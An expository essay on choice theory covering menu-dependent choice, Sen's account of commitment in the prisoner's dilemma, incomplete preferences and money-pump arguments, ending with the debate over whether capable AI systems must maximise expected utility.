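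However, the model places almost no restriction on the norm, so for any pattern of choices we could invent a norm that forbids everything except what the agent chose. Bossert and Suzumura say they are only offering a way to include whatever norm applies, not recommending arbitrary norms. To test the model, we therefore need separate evidence of the norm, such as the ratings of social appropriateness that Krupka and Weber collected.

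In an earlier model by Nick Baigent and Wulf Gaertner, a polite guest takes the second-best item in their own ranking, unless two or more are tied for best. This works for slices of cake if everybody wants the largest. But as Bossert and Suzumura point out, if the basket holds one apple and one orange and everyone else prefers oranges, a guest who prefers apples is not being polite by taking the orange.

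### Ranking properties instead of apples

Another approach is to ask what about the apple matters to Clara. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, treat each option as a bundle of properties, only some of which affect the agent's choice. Some properties, such as size, belong to a fruit whatever else is in the basket. Others, such as being the last of its kind, depend on both the fruit and the basket. A third sort, such as containing chocolate-covered fruit, belongs to the basket alone. An explanation specifies which properties matter to the agent in each situation and gives one fixed ranking of bundles of those properties.

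Their example is Polite Pauline, who avoids the last fruit of any kind and otherwise prefers larger fruit. From a basket with two small apples and one big banana, she takes a small apple. We can explain Clara's choices in this way if we add the option of taking nothing and rank it below an apple that is not the last and above one that is.

Another guest, Weak-willed William, has the same ranking as Pauline, but the smell of chocolate makes him forget about politeness. If someone adds a small chocolate-covered pear to the basket, he takes the big banana. Pauline always cares about the same properties, but whether a fruit has them can depend on the basket. With William, the basket also affects which properties he cares about. Dietrich and List suggest that something similar may happen when people respond differently to two descriptions of the same option.

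Their account resembles the earlier redescription of the last apple, but they don't build the description into the options. They point out that observers usually don't know in advance which properties an agent will consider. Also, in an ordinary sense, a slice of cake is the same slice whether or not a larger one is beside it. They therefore keep the options fixed and treat the agent's view of them as a hypothesis, which can lead to new predictions. If Clara cares about whether a fruit is the last of its kind, she should also leave the last mango, even if she has never been offered a mango.

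The choices this model rules out depend on the properties it includes. If two situations offer the same bundles of properties, the agent must choose the same bundles in both. Suppose the only properties are the kind of fruit, its size and whether it is the last of its kind. Then the model rules out taking an apple from a basket of two but nothing from a basket of three apples of the same size. Ines does this, so her choices refute the hypothesis that these are the only relevant properties. We could explain her choices by adding whether the basket holds an odd number of apples. But if we included every logically possible property, the model would again fit any choices, and Dietrich and List reject this as bad methodology.

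### How many orderings does it take?

Kalai and colleagues keep the original options but allow an agent to have several orderings. Each choice must be the best available according to at least one of them, and the fewer orderings the agent needs, the more informative the explanation. Clara needs two, one that ranks taking an apple above taking nothing and one that reverses that ranking.

They prove that with N options, an agent never needs more than N − 1 orderings. To see why, pick an option b that the agent does not choose from the full menu. For each of the other N − 1 options, make an ordering that puts that option first and b second. If the agent chooses something other than b from a menu, the ordering that puts the chosen option first explains the choice. If the agent chooses b, the menu can't be the full one, so some other option is missing. The ordering that puts the missing option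 first then ranks b above everything else on the menu.

Clara's two dinners involve three options: nothing, the green apple and the red apple. Two orderings would have been enough whatever she chose, so their fit is not evidence for the model. Fitting her choices with a few orderings is more impressive when there are more options. Kalai and colleagues prove that as the number of options, N, grows, the proportion of possible choice patterns that need fewer than N − 1 orderings approaches zero. Suppose there are ten apples of different sizes, and Clara takes the largest available unless only one is left. Counting the option of taking nothing, N is 11, so a choice pattern could need up to ten orderings, but hers needs only two.

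Under these two orderings, she never takes a small apple when a larger one is available. She could still take nothing from a full basket, because the model doesn't specify when each ordering applies. Kalai and colleagues admit their approach is crude in this respect. They discuss a diner, introduced by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa in 1957, who chooses chicken over steak but switches to steak when frog's legs are also on the menu. Two orderings explain the diner's choices well partly because the rule for switching between them is simple.

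We learn little about some polite guests by counting orderings. In another of Sen's examples, a guest always takes the second-largest slice of cake. With N slices, this requires log₂ N orderings, rounded up, so eight slices require three and sixteen require four. Nobody would guess from these orderings that the guest wants to avoid seeming greedy. Kalai and colleagues recommend their method mainly for cases where we know nothing about the agent's reasons.

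An agent with two standards does not always need two orderings, but some agents with two standards do. Suppose Karim has £100 and chooses the most generous option available unless it would leave him with less than £50, in which case he keeps everything. If he can either keep it all or give £20 to charity, he gives £20. But if he can also give all £100, he keeps everything, because the most generous option would now leave him with nothing. This breaks contraction consistency, so he needs two orderings.

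Lena thinks gifts under £50 do too little good, so she gives as much as she can if she can give at least £50, and otherwise keeps everything. She keeps her money when the only gift available is £20, but gives all £100 when she can. A single ordering fits her choices, with giving £100 first, keeping everything second and giving £20 last.

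## Two prisoners who both stay silent: Sen's case against a single ranking

Vera and Anton have burgled a house together, and the police are questioning them in separate rooms. Each can confess or stay silent. Both know what sentences will follow:

| | Anton stays silent | Anton confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Vera stays silent | 1 year each | Vera 10 years, Anton free |
| Vera confesses | Vera free, Anton 10 years | 6 years each |

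If Anton stays silent, Vera saves a year by confessing. If he confesses, she saves four years by confessing too. So she serves less time by confressing, whatever he does, and the same is true of him. But if both confess, they get six years each, when they could have had one each by staying silent. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Vera and Anton understand all of it, will never meet again, and both stay silent.

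People in laboratory versions of the game often stay silent too. In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) notes that game theorists are tempted to think these players aren't clever enough to see that only confessing is rational. He suspects that the players may be more sophisticated than the theory.

Clara's choices were hard to fit to a single ordering because they changed with the basket. Vera chooses once, from one menu, so an ordering that puts silence first fits her choice. Sen argues in *Rational Fools* that economists read too much into such an ordering.

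### Self-interest by definition

In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth took it as the first principle of economics that self-interest alone moves every agent. He thought this was close enough to the truth in war and trade, though he considered most of the people around him "impure" egoists, who weren't moved by self-interest alone. His main defence was that people in those settings don't aim at everybody's happiness. Sen replies that this leaves out the claims of families, friends, neighbours and social classes, which lie between the claims of oneself and those of everybody. The claims of an accomplice would also lie between the two.

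Later economists kept the principle without defending it as a claim about psychology. If Vera stays silent when she could have confessed, they infer that she prefers silence and assign it the higher utility. As long as her choices are consistent, she counts as maximising her own utility, whether she is an egoist, a "raving altruist" or a militant. Sen calls this an "enchanted world of definitions".

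Feinberg made a similar objection to egoism, but Sen worries most about the next step economists take, which is to infer that a person is better off because she chose something. *Rational Choice Theory, Commitment, and Toward a Rational Basis for Quitting Smoking* describes an earlier paper in which Sen distinguished several uses of "preference", including a person's choices, the motives behind them and the person's welfare.

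### Sympathy and commitment

Sen distinguishes two ways another person's fate can affect what someone does. Sympathy means that one person's welfare depends on another's. If the thought of Anton in prison makes Vera miserable, she spares herself pain by sparing him, so Sen regards acting from sympathy as egoistic in an important sense. Commitment, on his main definition, means choosing an act that you expect to leave you worse off than another available act would. Someone who feels sick on hearing about torture has sympathy, while someone who feels no worse but thinks it wrong and is ready to do something to stop it has a commitment. Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, count narrow self-interest as the third motive in Sen's argument.

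He illustrates the difference with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first protests that this is unfair. The second asks which one he would have taken, and he says the small one. The second then asks why he is complaining, since that is the one he got. If the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, he has lost nothing, because the other boy's pleasure would make up for having the smaller apple. His anger suggests that he would have taken the small apple because he thought he should.

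The main definition misses some people who act from duty. Suppose Vera knows that Anton is going to confess. She will get ten years in prison if she stays silent and six if she confesses, but confessing would also bring remorse as bad for her as five more years in prison. Silence is better for her by the equivalent of one year, so it doesn't count as commitment under this definition, even if she never thought about the remorse. Sen therefore offers a wider definition, which also counts her silence as commitment if she would have stayed silent in some situation where that wasn't best for her, for example if the remorse had been only as bad as two years in prison. He admits this is hard to establish, since people often don't know what they would have done.

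### Too many jobs for one ordering

According to Sen, economists expect one ordering to reflect a person's interests, represent her welfare, sum up her idea of what should be done and describe her actual choices. Suppose Vera knows Anton will confess but stays silent because she promised to. She has no sympathy for him and expects no remorse if she confesses. Her welfare ordering puts confessing first, but her choice fits an ordering that puts silence first. An economist who uses one ordering for both purposes must say either that Vera confessed, which is false, or that ten years in prison are better for her than six. Sen's "rational fool" has no use for these distinctions and relies on one ordering for every purpose.

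Sen says that committed people can choose as consistently as anyone else, so a single ordering may fit everything Vera does. But we couldn't infer her welfare or her values from it.

Sen thinks commitment has little effect on most shopping, with exceptions such as boycotts of South African avocados. It matters more for things that people share, such as parks and street lighting. Economists have worried that people will understate how much a park is worth to them if the town charges them according to their answer. Sen doubts that people always give the answer that benefits them most. He imagines a world in which they do. A stranger asks the way to the railway station, and a local points to the post office instead and asks him to post a letter on the way. The stranger agrees, intending to open it and look for valuables.

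Sen also gives the example of voting. One vote has almost no chance of deciding a large election, and casting it takes some trouble, yet many people vote.

### Acting on preferences one does not have

Suppose that when Vera compares outcomes, she cares only about how long she will spend in prison. Sen suggests that she might still have a reason to act as if she cared about something else.

Let w be the weight she would give to each year that Anton serves, compared with a year of her own. If Anton stays silent, confessing saves her one year and costs him nine, so she would stay silent if 9w is greater than 1. If Anton confesses, silence costs her four extra years and saves him six, so she would stay silent if 6w is greater than 4. Three values of w give three different orderings:

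- **w = 0.** She ranks outcomes by her own sentence. Going free while Anton serves ten years comes first, and she confesses whatever he does.
- **w = 0.2.** Her favourite outcome is that both stay silent, followed by going free alone, both confessing, and serving ten years alone. She stays silent if he does and confesses if he does.
- **w = 1.** She wants the two of them to serve as few years as possible in total. Both staying silent is best and both confessing is worst, with the other two outcomes tied in between. She stays silent whatever he does.

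If both prisoners act on the third ordering, each gets one year instead of six. Both are better off even by the first ordering, which is the one they actually have. Sen imagines a player who asks what preferences she would like the other player to have and then, in a roughly Kantian spirit, considers having them herself or behaving as if she did. If Vera only behaves as if she had them, anyone who infers her preferences from her behaviour will get them wrong.

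But Vera controls only her own behaviour. If Anton will stay silent whatever she does, she does better by her real ordering if she confesses. Acting on the third ordering benefits them as a pair, but she has to decide alone.

Sen can answer that this objection assumes the view of rationality he rejects. That view judges acts only by their consequences, looks at single acts instead of rules, and counts only the consequences for the agent. He thinks a reasonable person can reject any of these restrictions. Against the last, he cites the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who pointed out that if we may ask why anyone should give up her own happiness for another person's, we may also ask the egoist why she should give up a present pleasure for a greater one in the future. This answer makes commitment reasonable, but it doesn't show that Vera's selfish preferences give her a reason for it.

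Hammond (2008) describes players who might cooperate without any change in what they want. They act as if other people's willingness to follow a rule depended on their own, although they don't believe that one causes the other. Suppose Vera believes that she and Anton think alike, so she sees a 90 per cent chance that he will stay silent if she does, but only a 10 per cent chance if she confesses. She expects to serve 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 years if she stays silent and 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 years if she confesses. If she thought the chance was 90 per cent either way, she would expect to serve only 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 years by confessing. Standard game theory doesn't allow Vera's estimate of what Anton will do to depend on her own choice. Hammond shows that reasoning like hers can sustain cooperation in a game with many players, even when only some of them reason this way.

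### Ranking the rankings

Sen (1974) had already proposed in *Choice, Ordering and Morality* that people can rank orderings as well as options. He calls such a ranking a meta-ranking. Vera might think it morally best to act on the ordering that gives Anton's years the same weight as her own, next best to act on the one that gives them a fifth of that weight, and worst to act on the one that gives them none. This tells us more than her moral ideal alone would, because we also know which of the other two she thinks less bad if she can't live up to the ideal.

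A magistrate who wants burglars to confess would probably rank the same three orderings differently. Sen intends the method to work for any morality, and for political programmes, class interests and wishes about one's own tastes, such as his example of someone who wishes he didn't enjoy smoking so much. A meta-ranking may also have gaps, because a person may have no view about how two of the orderings compare.

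In Sen's main example, one ordering represents a person's welfare, including the pleasures and pains of sympathy. A second leaves sympathy out, and a third fits the person's actual choices. A morality might rank the third above the first, the first above the second, and some further ordering above all three. The person would then be behaving better than self-interest requires but not as well as she should.

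The meta-ranking would restore a single ordering at a higher level if people always acted on the ordering they ranked first. But Sen expects behaviour to be a compromise between morality and other aims. Dan can put a non-smoker's ordering at the top of his meta-ranking and still smoke.

A person's choices reveal at most the ordering that fits them, so Sen relies on introspection and conversation to discover her other orderings. One method he suggests is to show her several orderings and ask which is closest to the one that represents her welfare, much as police ask a witness which photograph looks more like the suspect. If an ordering seems further from her welfare when it reverses a strong preference than when it reverses a weak one, her answers can show how much better one option is for her than another.

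### "They were playing a different game"

An economist who treats preferences as a record of choices, as Binmore does, can reply that game theory is about utilities, and the table gives only years in prison. If Vera counts Anton's years equally with her own, silence is her best move whatever he does. On this view, she and Anton were never in a prisoner's dilemma, so their silence doesn't contradict the theory.

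The economist is right that nothing in the theory requires Vera to care only about her own sentence. But if staying silent is enough to prove that her payoffs were different, then by definition nobody can cooperate in a true prisoner's dilemma. We couldn't use the theory to predict whether two burglars will confess, because we would learn their payoffs only from what they did. The reply becomes testable if the economist first measures the payoffs in some other way, as Andreoni and Miller did when they used students' gifts to predict how often people would cooperate.

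Vera's payoffs are also hard to infer from one choice, because she chooses an act, not an outcome. She may prefer both staying silent to serving ten years alone, but if she stays silent, Anton's decision settles which of these she gets. If each of his years matters a fifth as much to her as one of her own, she will stay silent only if she thinks the chance that he will too is above 7/9, or about 78 per cent. Her silence might therefore mean that she cares a great deal about Anton, or that she cares a little and trusts him to stay silent.

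The police could learn more by telling her what Anton has done before she decides:

| What moves Vera | Told that Anton stayed silent | Told that Anton confessed |
|---|---|---|
| Her own sentence only | Confesses | Confesses |
| Her own sentence, with her choice as a sign of his | Confesses | Confesses |
| Both sentences, his at a fifth | Stays silent | Confesses |
| Both sentences equally | Stays silent | Stays silent |
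| A promise to stay silent | Stays silent | Stays silent |

The player in the second row stays silent only while she doesn't know what Anton has done, because once she knows, her own choice can't be evidence of what he did.

To separate the last two rows, the police could guarantee Anton's sentence whatever Vera says. She will then confess if she was silent to keep his sentence short, but not if she was keeping a promise. The economist can then add a term to her utility function that lowers her utility when she breaks a promise, but that term should also predict whether she keeps other promises.

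We can also ask whether Vera's ranking of outcomes has changed or whether she only acts as if it had. Suppose a clerk files a confession in her name by mistake, and nobody can undo it. She goes free, and Anton gets ten years. If she still ranks outcomes by her own sentence, this is excellent news. If she counts his years equally, it is much worse than both of them staying silent. Sinhababu holds that good news pleases us roughly in proportion to our desires. If so, her reaction would be evidence about which ordering she has.

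### Ten years for a promise

Now suppose Vera knows Anton has confessed. She dreads prison, no longer likes him, and expects to feel no remorse if she confesses too. She stays silent because she gave her word, and serves ten years instead of six.

Sen finds a similar case in Bernard Shaw's play *The Devil's Disciple*, in which Richard Dudgeon is willing to hang in another man's place. The man's wife assumes he is acting out of sympathy for her husband or love for her. Richard denies both and says he had no motive and no interest, but when it came to the point he couldn't take his own neck out of the noose and put another man's in.

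On Sen's account, Vera's choice is "counterpreferential". Out of commitment, she chose an act that she expected to leave her worse off than another would. She therefore chose against her preference, if preferring something means expecting to be better off with it.

Hausman would say that Vera preferred to stay silent. *Rational Choice Theory, Commitment, and Toward a Rational Basis for Quitting Smoking* explains that he wants economists to keep a single concept of preference, a ranking of options that takes everything into account. Her promise was among the things she took into account, so her commitment is already part of her preference. He also denies that economists commonly use "prefer" to mean "expect to be better off with". Sen would rather keep several senses of the word, because they give economists more tools, as long as nobody confuses one sense with another.

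Sen and Hausman can agree about Vera's dread, her promise, the four extra years and what she did. Nothing we could observe about her would show which of them is right about the word "prefer". Hausman can keep the rule that people choose what they prefer, but he can't infer from Vera's silence that staying silent was good for her. Sen's usage ties preference to welfare, and in that sense people don't always choose what they prefer.

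*Rational Choice Theory, Commitment, and Toward a Rational Basis for Quitting Smoking* itself favours Hausman's concept and adds that commitments don't compete with desires. It draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that people make their commitments explicit when they talk about what they want. On this view, if Vera says "I want to keep my word", she is expressing her commitment, and we don't need to look for a separate desire that outweighed her fear of prison.

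Sen also argues for a stronger claim in *Why Exactly Is Commitment Important for Rationality?* (2005), that people can follow rules that take them beyond the pursuit of their own goals, even when those goals include the good of others. In *Construing Sen on Commitment* (2005), Philip Pettit accepts that people sacrifice their own interests, but he doubts that anyone can act intentionally on a goal that isn't hers, because on the usual account an intentional act comes from the agent's own desires and beliefs. On that account, if Vera acts to spare Anton six years, sparing him has become her goal.

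Schmid, who argued that a passer-by can act on a stranger's desire, defends Sen in the *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* by pointing to shared goals. He grants that nobody can pursue another individual's goal without making it their own. But two people can share a goal that is more than a goal each has individually, and Vera and Anton may have had one when they planned the burglary. This defence is weaker once Anton has confessed, since he seems to have abandoned any goal they shared.

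It is hard to find an observation that would decide between Sen and Pettit. A person with a goal usually looks for other ways to reach it, so if Vera's goal is a shorter sentence for Anton, she should be willing to help him find a good lawyer. If she won't help him, she may be following a rule against informing on people. But Pettit could say that her goal was to avoid being an informer.

He thinks Sen reached the stronger claim because he assumed that a person's own goals must be standing ones that form an integrated system. Without this assumption, Vera can form a new goal in the interview room, perhaps for that occasion only, of putting Anton's good before her own. She then acts on her own goal when she stays silent. But no ordering based on the goals she had that morning would have predicted her silence.

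## A choice between two careers: options that an agent does not rank

Maya has two job offers. A law firm would pay her £40,000 a year and an orchestra £28,000, and after weeks of thinking she prefers neither. Then the firm raises its offer by £500. She likes the firm's new offer better than its old one, but she still doesn't prefer it to the orchestra's.

Suppose Maya had been indifferent between music and law at £40,000. She prefers law at £40,500 to law at £40,000, so by transitivity she would prefer the higher offer to music. She doesn't, so she wasn't indifferent. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument, and its conclusion is that Maya's preferences violate completeness. A critic could save completeness by saying that she is indifferent between music and each of the firm's offers, but then her preferences aren't transitive. Either way, she has no preference ordering, and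 no utility function represents her preferences.

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) calls this a preferential gap and contrasts it with indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots, each holding ten $1 bills, will prefer whichever pot gets an eleventh. But if she can't decide between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, adding a dollar to the egg may leave her just as undecided.

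An agent's preferences have a gap only if the agent would not rank two options even after comparing them. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, treats a preference as a disposition to rank two options if one were to compare them. A person could therefore have complete preferences without having compared every pair of options, just as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing all the sums in advance. Maya's preferences do have a gap, because she has compared the jobs and still does not rank them.

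She still has to take one of them. If she joins the orchestra, an observer can explain her choice with an ordering that puts music first. But she might just as easily have picked music over law at £40,500 in March, and law at £40,000 over music in April. Since she also prefers more pay to less, no single ordering would explain these choices.

### Why she might prefer neither

Maya may have a ranking but not know what it is. Uncertainty about how the jobs will turn out isn't enough to explain her hesitation, because an agent who maximises expected utility gives each job a single number, and if the numbers are equal, £500 breaks the tie. But Maya could rank music far above law without knowing it, and then £500 wouldn't change which job she prefers. A trial month in each job might show her what she wanted all along. On this reading, the small-improvement argument starts from a false premise,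 that she prefers neither job.

"Better" may also be vague. Music is clearly better for her if law pays £29,000, and law is clearly better if it pays £200,000, but there is no exact salary at which law becomes better. John Broome treats supposed cases of incomparable options as vagueness of this kind. If he is right, it may be neither true nor false that law at £40,000 is better than music, and the argument can't begin by assuming that it is false.

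Joseph Raz thought that some options are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. He also called such options "incommensurable". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* notes that other philosophers, including Ruth Chang, use the two words for different things.

Chang (2002) argues in *The possibility of parity* that hard cases can be comparable. Her example is a choice between careers in accounting and skydiving. She accepts that neither is better and that they aren't equally good, but says they may be "on a par", a fourth way for two things to compare besides better, worse and equally good.

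Chang argues that such options are comparable, using what she calls the chaining argument. It starts with a musical job that is clearly worse than law because the orchestra is awful and there is almost no pay. A series of tiny improvements then turns it into the job that Maya has been offered. It seems implausible that one tiny improvement could make two comparable jobs incomparable. If none does, Maya's actual offers are comparable.

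Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this reasoning exploits the vagueness of "is comparable with". A similar argument concludes that one grain of sand is a heap, because removing a single grain from a heap always leaves a heap. Boot also sides with Raz, holding that the small-improvement argument supports incomparability rather than a fourth relation.

These philosophers mainly discuss which career is better, not which one a person prefers. But if Maya's preferences follow her judgements of what is better, both Raz's and Chang's accounts leave her without a complete ordering. Completeness requires her to prefer one job or be indifferent between them, so calling the jobs "on a par" doesn't make her ordering complete. Only the first reading gives her a complete ranking, though she hasn't discovered it.

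### Looking for gaps in what people choose

An experimenter who makes people pick one option from each pair can't easily tell a gap in their preferences from indifference or a weak preference. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) describes an experiment in which participants could choose more than one item from a menu. Each participant received money at the start and then saw menus one at a time. At the end, the experimenters drew one menu at random, reminded the participant what she had chosen from it, and gave her an item from that menu.

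The payments gave people a reason to answer carefully. Suppose a participant starts with £10:

| First decision | What happens at the end | Cash kept |
|---|---|---|
| She chose every item on the menu | She gets one of them at random | £10 |
| She chose some of the items | She now picks one of those | £10 |
| She chose some of the items | She now picks one she had left out | Less than £10 |

A participant can therefore say that several items are acceptable without losing money, but she loses money if she goes back on a choice. Suppose she chooses both a £20 book voucher and a concert ticket. She might be indifferent between them or have a gap in her preferences. If she then takes a £21 voucher over the £20 one, but still chooses both when offered the £21 voucher and the ticket, indifference can't explain all three answers. The design can still miss gaps, because choosing both items means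 accepting one at random, and someone who dislikes leaving things to chance may pick just one even though she doesn't prefer it to the other.

Other evidence comes from asking the same question in two ways. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) discusses work by Amos Tversky and colleagues, who asked people about two programmes for cleaning up a polluted beach. In a "choice" task, people say which programme they want. In a "matching" task, they fill in a missing figure to make the programmes equally good, and researchers infer from it which one they should prefer. The researchers expected people to give more weight to pollution when choosing directly, and psychologists have found systematic differences between the two methods. People whose answers favour different programmes depending on the method may have no settled preference, or one of the methods may distort the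 preference they have.

Economists have also looked for gaps in voters' preferences. Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025), in *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, give each option an upper and a lower utility instead of a single number, so that some options are not comparable. They show how data on a population's choices can refute the hypothesis that everyone's preferences are complete, and they apply their methods to the 2018 midterm elections in Ohio. Their test applies to the population as a whole, so it can't identify which voters have gaps.

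### Paying to go round in a circle

Even if people have gaps, an economist may say that they shouldn't, because gaps cost them money. This argument is modelled on the money pump, which exploits circular preferences, as the dealer did with the stamp collector. In Gustafsson's version, set in 1955, a dean offers a new academic a full professorship at $5,000. She would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because it pays much more. She prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to that, because it has more prestige for slightly less money. For the same reason, she prefers the full professorship at $5,000 to the associate one. The dean takes a $20 bribe for each swap, so after three swaps she is back at the full professorship and has lost $60.

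She could avoid this if she foresaw the later swaps. Before the second swap, she would see that becoming an associate professor leads to a third, which would leave her a full professor but $60 poorer. She would prefer to stay an assistant professor, so she would stop after one bribe.

However, Gustafsson shows that the dean can still get money from her, even though she looks ahead, by changing the order of his offers. He first asks for $20 to let her keep the full professorship and end the meeting. If she refuses, he will offer her the associate professorship. If she refuses that too, he will offer the assistant professorship. She reasons backwards from the last offer, where she would give up the full professorship to be an assistant professor. She prefers being an associate professor to being an assistant professor, so she would accept the second offer. Refusing to pay would therefore make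 her an associate professor, and she prefers to be a full professor with $20 less. So she pays $20 to keep a post that she could have kept for nothing by refusing every offer.

### Swapping law for music and back

Maya's preferences contain no circle, so the dean's scheme doesn't work on her. But suppose she has accepted the law job at £40,500, and a recruiter offers to swap it for the orchestra. She doesn't prefer the law job, so she may agree. Then he offers to swap the orchestra for the law job at £40,000. She doesn't prefer the orchestra either, so she may agree again. If she accepts both swaps, she ends up with the job she started with but earns £500 less.

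Maya's preferences don't require her to accept both swaps, whereas the academic's preferences required her to pay. The recruiter may trade Maya the orchestra job for the law job and be left with the law job, which might be no use to him.

Thornley proposes that an agent never choose anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. This simple rule protects Maya completely. Once she has given up law at £40,500, she can't take law at £40,000, so she stays in the orchestra. She has no preference between music and the lower-paid law job, so she can follow the rule without going against her preferences.

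Thornley shows that this is true in general if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can reason backwards from them. Suppose Maya has turned down one job and now has to choose between two others. The rule could make her act against her preferences only if it excluded the one she likes better. But then that job would be worse than the one she turned down and, by transitivity, so would the other. She would have foreseen this and would not have turned down the first job.

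The rule can leave her with no permitted option if she doesn't foresee what choices she will face later. If she leaves the law job at £40,500 for the orchestra and the orchestra unexpectedly closes, she may have to choose between law at £40,000 and unemployment. She likes both less than the job she gave up, so the rule forbids both.

The rule also makes her choices depend on the past. Suppose her friend Joel has the same preferences and also plays in the orchestra, but nobody ever offered him £40,500. He may accept the law job at £40,000, while Maya must refuse it. An observer who knows only their current options can't explain the difference. Maya's choice depends on an option that is no longer available, whereas Clara's choices depended on what else was in the fruit basket. As with the last apple, we could describe Maya's option as "law at £40,000 after giving up £40,500", but we would have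 to say which parts of an agent's history may be included in the description of an option.

### Gustafsson's case for completeness

Gustafsson thinks that a rational agent would ignore options that are no longer available. He also thinks he can construct a pump that forces someone like Maya to pay. Suppose she holds the law job at £40,000, knows that the recruiter will make these offers in order, and finds fees of £100 or £200 too small to settle her choice between law and music:

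1. Pay £100, keep the law job and end the meeting.
2. If she refuses, pay £200, keep the law job and end the meeting.
3. If she refuses again, take the orchestra job for nothing.
4. If she refuses that, either keep the law job for nothing or pay £100 for the orchestra job.

At the fourth offer, she might choose either job. So if she refuses the free orchestra job at the third offer, she might end up paying £100 for it, and she can't get anything she prefers to having it for free. Gustafsson argues that it is irrational to risk a loss with no possible gain, so she would accept the third offer. At the second offer, she is therefore choosing between the law job for £200 and the orchestra job for nothing, and might choose either. Refusing the first offer could therefore lead her to pay £200 for the law job, and can't lead to anything she prefers to paying £100 for the law job. So she pays £100,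 though she could have kept the law job for nothing by refusing every offer.

Thornley's rule blocks this pump too. If Maya reaches the fourth offer, she has already turned down the orchestra job when it was free, so she won't pay £100 for it. Once she has refused to pay £100 for the law job, she won't pay £200 for it either. She can refuse the first offer knowing that she will end up with one of the jobs for free.

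Gustafsson discusses a similar approach, in which people stick to a plan unless they prefer to abandon it. He accepts that this would block his argument if rationality required people to follow the approach, but he doesn't see why it would. By the fourth offer, the free orchestra job is gone. If Maya prefers neither remaining option to the other, he sees nothing irrational in her taking either.

In comments on LessWrong, an online forum, Thornley replies that sticking to a plan demands much less of an agent with gaps than of an agent with circular preferences. The academic would have to turn down the assistant professorship even though she prefers it to the contract she holds. Maya only has to use her earlier decisions to break ties. This reply doesn't show that she would be irrational to break them differently, but she can benefit from the rule without being obliged to follow it. Gustafsson's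 argument therefore gives her a reason to complete her preferences only if she can't, or won't, let her past choices guide her.

### Must a capable machine maximise expected utility?

The difference between what rationality requires and what an agent will do matters in AI safety, where researchers have used money pumps to predict how agents will behave. In 2007 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid exploitation. Later writers, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, developed the idea, often citing "coherence theorems". These supposedly prove that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to choose a dominated strategy, one that is worse than an available alternative in some way the agent cares about and better in none. They argued that a sufficiently advanced machine wouldn't choose such a strategy, so it would maximise expected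 utility.

Thornley went through the cited theorems and found none that proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about which preferences fit an expected-utility function, not about losses. The same is true of a similar theorem by Leonard Savage, which also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences. "Dutch book" arguments show only that inconsistent degrees of belief can lead an agent into a sure loss. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. According to Thornley, Omohundro overlooked completeness.

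A critic compared this to announcing that there are no impossibility theorems about voting because the assumptions of Kenneth Arrow's theorem may not always hold. Thornley replied that he was using earlier authors' definition of a coherence theorem, and that no theorem meets it. A follow-up post, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, states the claim more precisely and argues that it is false in general.

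Another critic tried to supply the missing step by suggesting that a trader could complete a money pump by moving an agent either way across its gaps, the pairs of options it does not rank, since it has no preference that would make it object. Under Thornley's rule, however, the agent can refuse such trades. Another pointed out that an agent with incomplete preferences needs foresight, backward reasoning and the rule itself to avoid losses, and that an agent with one gap hardly differs from an ordinary maximiser. Thornley agreed, but added that an agent with many gaps may behave very differently.

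Under Thornley's rule, such an agent could, for example, swap music for law, swap back, and then refuse law with a pay rise. An agent with complete preferences that made both swaps would have to be indifferent between the two jobs, so it would accept law with the pay rise.

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, suspects, unlike Thornley, that the money pump for completeness works when the aim is just to model a machine's behaviour. But he thinks the prediction fails for other reasons. For example, nobody has found a true money pump for continuity. The closest case is an agent that will always pay a penny to avoid some terrible outcome, however unlikely, which may be unwise but isn't a guaranteed loss.

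Bales also doubts that developers or competition would remove every exploitable preference. An agent loses nothing from such a preference unless someone exploits it, and to do that an adversary has to know about it and be able to offer the right trades. Lying or making threats may be easier, and both also work on expected-utility maximisers. Making preferences fully consistent also takes effort and computing power that could go into other abilities.

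A company board can have circular preferences even if each director has a consistent ordering. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. By majority vote, the board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Boards still vote this way in very competitive markets, so either the danger of exploitation is small or voting has advantages that outweigh it. Bales makes a much weaker claim than Omohundro did, concluding that pressure to avoid exploitation may push machines closer to maximising expected utility, especially when someone is likely to exploit them.

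### An agent as a committee

A board that must agree unanimously may not rank some pairs of options, but unlike a board that votes by majority, it won't prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI researcher John Wentworth models a single agent as a board that must agree unanimously. Each member has its own utility function, and the agent moves from one option to another only if this leaves no member worse off.

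We can model Maya as a committee of two, one member caring about money and the other about playing music:

| | Money member | Music member |
|---|---|---|
| Law at £40,000 | 5 | 2 |
| Law at £40,500 | 6 | 2 |
| Orchestra | 2 | 7 |

The committee accepts a move from the lower-paid law job to the better-paid one, because the money member gains and the music member loses nothing. One member vetoes every move between the orchestra and either law job. This is the pattern in the small-improvement argument. Wentworth argues that a large enough committee can represent any preferences over finitely many options, as long as the preferences contain no circles. In *The shape of incomplete preferences*, Nau (2006) proves a related result for gambles. If we drop completeness from a standard set of conditions, a set of expected utilities, rather than a single one, represents the preferences.

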